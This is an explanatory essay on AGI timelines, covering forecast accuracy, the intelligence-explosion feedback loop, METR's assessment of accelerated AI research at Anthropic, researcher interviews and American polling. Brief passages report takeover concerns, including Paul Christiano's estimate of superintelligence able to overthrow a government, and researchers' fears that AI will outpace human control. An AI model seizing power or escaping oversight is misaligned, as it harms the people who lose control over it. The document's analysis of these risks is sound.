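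Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the same promises shape government. If people accept that AGI is inevitable and that only a few companies understand it, those companies can present themselves as its natural managers, and democratic regulation seems outdated. Talk of a race with China strengthens the case for large public projects and for treating AI companies as national assets.

The paper shows that talk of AGI and large investments go together, and that the talk benefits the people raising money. But its analysis of public statements and documents can't show how much of the money the talk attracted, since investors could also see ChatGPT's success. The theory is also hard to test because it treats both warnings about AI and calls to leave AI alone as parts of the same hype, so almost anything a technology leader says seems to support it. And some promises about AGI are no longer vague, such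 as Anthropic's forecast for early 2027, which can soon be checked.

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson made a more political version of the complaint in a September 2026 post, *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*. Bryson (2026) predicts that nothing deserving the word "launch" will happen to AI within six months, and says the urgent problems are elections, war, extreme inequality and climate change, which Bryson sees as failures of governance that the label "AI" obscures. Bryson also accuses the technology industry of getting Britain to pay £100 million a year for lobbyists inside its AI Security Institute. The post, which Bryson calls a rant, offers no evidence for that description of the institute's staff. Its broader point is reasonable, since attention is limited, but inequality would remain a serious problem however far away AGI was.

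In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the whole debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the dream still shapes discussion. But an idea's origin in fiction is little evidence of whether it is true, since real technologies such as submarines have appeared in fiction too.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop meant to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, but the participants found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, explains why. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, from a first draft by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini.

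Both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the result would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Both therefore expected the economy to look ordinary in 2026, so low unemployment today doesn't show which side is right.

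All five thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail sometimes to book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human values, and that today's systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own. Their disagreements are mostly about what happens later:

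| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arise? | Companies automate AI research, more likely than not within a decade | Only through slow feedback from the real world |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that automated AI research is close | Little about whether AI can replace workers |
| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Probably within 10 years, plausibly within five | Probably much later |
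| Must AI share human values to be safe? | Yes, once it is far more capable than people | It helps, but other controls can manage the risk |

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Some of the predictions that both camps shared have not held up. The group expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". OpenAI published mathematical results in October 2026, more than two years earlier, so the prediction was wrong if mathematics counts as science. The group also expected that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods until strong AGI arrived. By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan saw mounting evidence that agents could do this on certain kinds of tasks.

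They no longer agree on the date either. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so everyone could say it would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study that possibility and the obstacles to AI's spread. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They also want to remove some of the obstacles their theory describes. If clinical trials delay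 new medicines, for example, they ask whether testing can become faster.

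## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with events

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes. But many people who give dates for AGI have also made forecasts about the next year or two, and some of those can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and also chose which questions to compare, so the comparison is not neutral. Most gradings by other people point the same way.

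### LEAP's short-term forecasts

In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that its experts were substantially underestimating progress.

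A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the quarter had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% is five correct answers. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 was a smaller advance than it appears from the percentages. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole error.

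The panel made a similar mistake in forecasting METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

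A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. That same April, the AI Futures Project put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which would give 5.5 to 6.5 hours. The panel seems to have given too much weight to the older, slower trend. Todd admits making this mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the recent acceleration would last. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for some acceleration, but within weeks thought the resulting forecasts were much too conservative.

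LEAP's forecast about mathematics has to be scored differently because the panelists gave probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median estimate for 2040 was 60%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 30% to 81%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, and in November independent checks confirmed an AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

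A common way to score a probability p is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Score = (p − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the event happens, an expert who said 81% scores 0.04, one who said 60% scores 0.16, and one who said 30% scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would score. A single event can't show that the last expert is a bad forecaster, since things with a 30% chance do happen. The panel's forecast for 2030 looks worse than its forecast for 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the 2030 forecast as 20%, and the event came little more than a year after the survey.

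Other forecasts about mathematics were further off. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, which Todd cites, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

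In June 2026, the central forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, based on answers from only 17 people. The question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a forecaster could have expected a proof in 2026 and still given a later date.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. According to Todd, most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But they underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

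In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI's benchmark scores, superforecasters especially. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, defined partly by passing a two-hour Turing test, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. The superforecasters' benchmark errors are a reason to suspect that 2060 was too late, but they don't show by how many years.

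### The 2025 forecasting survey

A group that already expected fast progress predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most participants had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
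|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters had expected companies not to publish high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

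The same people were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion.

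People who follow AI closely underestimated how much customers would pay for it and expected the public to worry about it more than it did. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### Company leaders' deadlines

Company leaders' best-known predictions have often missed their dates. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a site that tracks prominent claims, had settled five predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true.

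Todd nevertheless thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. The two assessments are compatible because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a failure, while Todd counts it as a small error. In June 2026, for example, Amodei wrote that models produced most of the code at leading AI companies, but this came later than he had predicted and applied to far fewer programmers.

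Altman's prediction is harder to grade. Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so companies were paying for agents to do real work. Whether that counts as joining the workforce depends on whether an agent has to replace an employee or only help one. Musk's claim was far off on any ordinary reading.

The Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold rather than careful, so its 20% success rate probably makes the leaders look less accurate than they are. Success rates also depend on how difficult the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 of its own 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as correct, but that result is hard to interpret without other forecasts on the same questions.

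Leaders' claims can still be useful evidence. LEAP panelists who gave high probabilities in their forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems cited a claim Demis Hassabis made in January 2025 in their explanations, and they turned out to be closer than the panelists who dismissed the claim and gave low probabilities.

### How the authors grade "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most predictions because its events have dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the story's pace. In July they revised this to about 75% as more data came in, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%.

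These percentages can be turned into dates:

Time in reality = time in the story ÷ pace

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes a rise from automated coding to superintelligence that starts 21 months after publication and takes up 2027. If events move at 65% of the story's pace, the rise would start after about 32 months, in December 2027. At 75%, it would start after 28 months, in August 2027. This calculation assumes that the story has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed.

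Some predictions in AI 2027 were close. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion in 2025, and the actual figure reached about $20 billion. It also described coding agents that sometimes saved days of work and personal assistants that struggled to find many users, and its authors consider both descriptions broadly accurate. Other predictions were further off. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was closer to zero to two months. By August 2026, its authors saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted would happen by then. The largest numerical miss was on public attention.

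Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the measures and graded themselves. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power, so they averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating, which gave a score of 65%. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75%. But they published their misses and the calculations behind their score, which is more than most forecasters do.

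The larger limitation is that the story's most unusual claims are about 2027. The same limitation applies to *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name. It grades three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open, and two as too early to grade. The essay's central forecast was AGI by 2027, and the accuracy of its earlier predictions is only modest evidence that this will come true.

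### Why benchmark scores don't settle the date of AGI

In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year's benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it sooner. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. So although the people surveyed were about right on benchmarks, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, their accuracy doesn't show that HLMI is on course for 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions this inference but calls it naive.

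A result helps to decide between two views only if they gave it different probabilities. For someone weighing short timelines against long ones:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the result if short timelines are right ÷ chance if long timelines are right)

If those who expect short timelines and those who expect long ones both gave a 50% chance that AI would pass 40% on FrontierMath in 2025, the ratio of their probabilities is 1. The result then does not change the odds of short timelines, however impressive the score. If the short-timelines side had said 60% and the other side 10%, a pass would have raised those odds sixfold, and someone who began with a 50% belief in short timelines should have moved to about 86%.

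Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still be decades apart on when AGI will arrive, because Lifland considers benchmarks much stronger evidence of how close AGI is than Erdil does. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running at once, so a model could beat the experts on RE-Bench without being able to replace them at work.

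Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except that revenue grew faster than either group predicted. Revenue reflects usefulness better than benchmark scores do, but it doesn't clearly favor one group's view either, because it doesn't show whether AI is replacing workers or only helping them.

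### A forecast that would separate the two sides

The forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026 the institute found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench, so Cowen's forecast was much closer. The disagreement was easy to settle because both men had given dates for the same measurable event, and one of those dates was near.

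A similar test for AGI would have to involve work without quick, clear feedback. Wiblin (2026) considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting, and describes attempts to measure it. In one, AI agents organise live events, and in others, AI managers run a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Such experiments show what current systems can do, but to compare the two sides' forecasts, people would have to agree on a pass mark and a deadline and write down their probabilities in advance.

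For example, a test might require an AI agent to take over the accounts of twenty small firms it had never worked for and keep them for six months, without retraining or anyone correcting its mistakes. The agent would pass if outside auditors judged its work at least as good as the previous accountant's at fifteen of the firms. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should think there is a good chance that an agent will pass by the end of 2028. Erdil, who thinks long and messy projects will be among the last things AI masters, should think the chance is much lower. Neither result would prove when AGI will arrive, but either should change some minds, unlike another FrontierMath record.

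Forecasters could also ask directly about the disputed link between benchmark scores and use at work. For example, if AI reaches 90% on a benchmark of office work by the end of 2027, how many firms will let it do that work unsupervised two years later? The answer would be a conditional forecast, which nobody can score unless the condition comes true. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how well this skill carries over to conditional ones.

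## Whether AI that does AI research will speed progress sharply

Most short timelines depend on the forecast that if AI takes over the work of the people who build AI, progress will speed up sharply. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme version, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Kokotajlo expects something like this within a few years. Erdil thinks it could happen, but probably not that soon. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, even though the benefits might still spread slowly outside AI companies.

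### How the loop works

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model does more and better research, as though the company had hired more researchers. That work adds to the company's total research effort, which also includes the computing power it uses for experiments. The extra effort produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again.

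How far this goes depends on how much of each gain survives a trip round the loop. Suppose a new model increases the research work a company gets done by 10%. The company has no more chips than before, so its total effort rises by only 6%, and the better model that results increases research work by another 5%. Call the ratio of the new gain to the old one r, which here is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. If r stays the same, the gains add up to roughly:

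Total gain = 10% × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …)

With r at 0.5, the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, adding up to about 20%. With r at 1, each trip around the loop adds another 10%, so the loop keeps itself going at a steady pace. With r above 1, each gain is larger than the last and progress accelerates. In simple terms, an intelligence explosion requires each gain in research ability to produce a further gain at least as large. It also requires r to stay at 1 or above, and r could start at 1.5 but drop below 1 once the easy improvements run out.

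Davidson thinks automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster even if it never accelerated further, and that people aren't ready for even that speedup.

### What could weaken it

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company with enough computing power for a hundred large experiments can run only a hundred, even with a million artificial researchers, though it may choose them better. Davidson has seen economists endorse the view that the slower-growing input limits how fast research advances, so extra research work achieves little unless computing power also grows faster. He thinks recent events at Anthropic rule this view out, because the pace of progress there roughly doubled while computing power grew no faster than before.

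That conclusion depends on whether AI's research work caused the doubling. If Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests, the same evidence supports much weaker conclusions about the loop. Chips could also limit progress later. Some new methods may work only in very large models, so nobody could discover them without first building larger models.

Good ideas may also get harder to find, because researchers usually make the easiest improvements first. If the next doubling of ability takes four times as much research as the last, a workforce twice as productive will still take longer to reach it. Recent evidence points slightly the other way. Davidson attributes part of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and has made progress easier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*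 (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. According to the company's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

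The share of the work that people still do limits the speed-up, as it does in software engineering. If human decisions take up a tenth of a research project's time, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on this feedback loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between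 March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. It is much less sure of its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

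Outsiders can check little of this. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so confirmation bias is unlikely to explain their conclusion.

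Progress at twice the old pace is not yet an explosion. If it stays there, four years of progress at the old rate will take two years. But suppose the pace doubles again each time AI completes what used to be a year's progress. The four years of progress then take:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 ≈ 11 months

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single change of pace isn't enough evidence to tell whether the acceleration will compound.

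Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In a stock-market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the investigation or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

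### METR's time horizons

METR also tracks what models can do without help, using the "time horizon" measure introduced by Kwa and colleagues (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, with d as the number of months per doubling, the wait for a longer horizon is:

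Months = d × log₂(target in hours ÷ 27)

The table compares the current rate with seven months per doubling, the average from 2019 to 2025.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month's work) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 2,000 hours (a year's work) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

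The starting point is uncertain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the longest tasks AI can complete at about a working week. Starting from 40 hours would make the dates projected at the current rate two months earlier. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR updated its tests in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. As an example of the resulting uncertainty, Cotra cites METR's estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

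ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error of this kind in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, that would move each date in the table by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

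The choice of starting year makes a bigger difference. In the January update, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the fastest of these rates, a 2,000-hour horizon is 18 months away.

### Why the line may bend

Progress could slow because companies have already made some of the easiest gains. While reinforcement learning used a small part of their computing power, they could expand it much faster than their total budgets. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of spending. It put growth at about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same rate, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

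Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may also have been easier to achieve than it looked. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, but month-long tasks could be harder or easier than that pattern suggests.

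Growth in task length could speed up if the feedback loop is strong, since better models would help to build their successors sooner. Beyond some length, longer tasks may also require fewer new skills. Someone who can keep track of a six-month project can probably manage a year-long one. Growth may have sped up in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five. But the wide confidence interval makes this weak evidence of a lasting change.

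### Why a long time horizon is not AGI

A model with a 167-hour time horizon would still fail half the tasks of that length, and those tasks would mostly be software projects with a clear goal and a checkable result. A month of office administration, by contrast, consists of hundreds of small, connected tasks, many of which change halfway through.

Progress on easily checked work may not carry over to work that calls for judgment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's November tests included some tasks that called for judgment, and models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

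Naam calculated a 33-fold gap between METR-based estimates and OpenAI's own work, and a 41-fold gap for Google. OpenAI's gap is about five doublings, so if AI improved as quickly on real work as on benchmarks, its performance on real work would be 18 months behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's gap grew between June and October, so the delay could be longer. But the companies' staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would make progress on real work look slower than it is.

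### What 25 researchers said

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed people who had thought in more detail than most survey respondents about AI that does AI research. They invited 182 people, and 25 took part in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and other firms. Of the 25, 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make every other AI risk worse, or that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

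The figure of 20 out of 25 is a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. People who dismiss the idea had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. In the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2023, only 29% of those asked thought the argument for explosive progress was likely to be broadly correct.

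The interviews are more useful for understanding why people disagree. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more doubtful about explosive growth. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress, and participants from the companies acknowledged that strong believers tend to join these companies.

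Participants on both sides often expected that coming up with good research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five.

The paper gives two different figures for how many participants expected companies to keep such models to themselves. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use". In the body, the figure is ten of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question. Another four expected public release, and six said it depended on the company or on government action. Even if all six are counted as expecting internal use, the total is only 16. The abstract may use a looser test, but the body explains its count, so ten of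 20 is the safer figure.

The most common argument for secrecy was that releasing a model would help competitors, while the most common one for release was that companies need revenue. Both pressures have turned out to be real. Companies sell very capable models, but METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic depends partly on models the public can't use.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, for a podcast in November. According to the introduction, they disagree mainly about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

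The transcript is a little different: Erdil gives a 10–20% chance over the next three years, to late 2029, so the 20% is the top of a range for a longer period. The estimate is also for a particular kind of explosion, a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data, and the improvements multiply many times over before they run out. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not think the evidence is strong enough to make this likely.

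Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably speed up a lot, and today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly. Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

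Their forecasts combine two questions:

Chance of an explosion = chance that AI automates its own research in time × chance that progress then accelerates sharply

Someone who answers 80% and 70% gets a combined chance of 56%. Someone who also answers 80% to the first question but puts the chance of sharp acceleration at 25% gets 20%. With numbers like these, which are only illustrative, two people could agree on when AI will automate research and still be as far apart as Kokotajlo and Erdil. Erdil's main reason for doubt is about what happens after automation.

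The gap between 20% and 50% is smaller than the two men's reputations suggest. A single result four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move a person from 20% (odds of one to four) to 50% (one to one). According to Patel, both men consider the difference fairly small and think either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is also worried about the near future. He sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

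### What would settle it by the end of 2028

Impressive results alone probably won't settle the dispute. When Field and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds, some suggested success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of new algorithms, and one mentioned a 40-hour time horizon. Alpöge has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and at the current rate AI will reach a 40-hour horizon in about two months. Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree.

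A better test would track the pace of progress as AI takes over more of the research. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the normal pace. Davidson expects automation to bring progress to two or three times the normal pace even without further acceleration. If AI does nearly all the research at a leading company by the end of 2028 and progress has levelled off at around three times the old pace, Erdil's doubts about the loop will look right. Kokotajlo's view will look right if progress has instead reached ten times the old pace and is still accelerating without faster growth in computing power.

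Companies could measure this more directly by recording how much computing power they need to train a model as good as one from a year earlier. Better methods reduce that amount but buying more chips doesn't, so this measure is close to what Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. The measure would also remain useful after models reach the top of today's benchmarks. Companies would still have to report how much computing power they used in the experiments that found the better methods.

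If people are still choosing research directions at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's dates will have been wrong, but the effects of full automation will remain untested. A deliberate slowdown, which some employees of AI companies have urged, would also leave them untested.

The answer may also be known but not public. To settle the question, an outside evaluator would have to publish figures on computing power and internal models, the kind of information companies least want their competitors to have.

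## What the public and policy specialists think

Most voters and officials have never trained an AI model, but they will influence how governments respond to AI. In 2026 several pollsters asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast, and two think tanks surveyed people who work on foreign policy and national security. The public expects less progress than LEAP's experts do and is less enthusiastic about it. The national security specialists expect AGI about 15 years sooner than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI.

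### Five American polls

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. In each poll, most respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop, with majorities ranging from 55% to 77%.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Wording | Too fast, slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving "too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | 59% |
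| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies "stop" or "slow down" developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep "the current pace", or "move faster"? | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or "at about the right place" (as printed)? | 64% |
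| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% |

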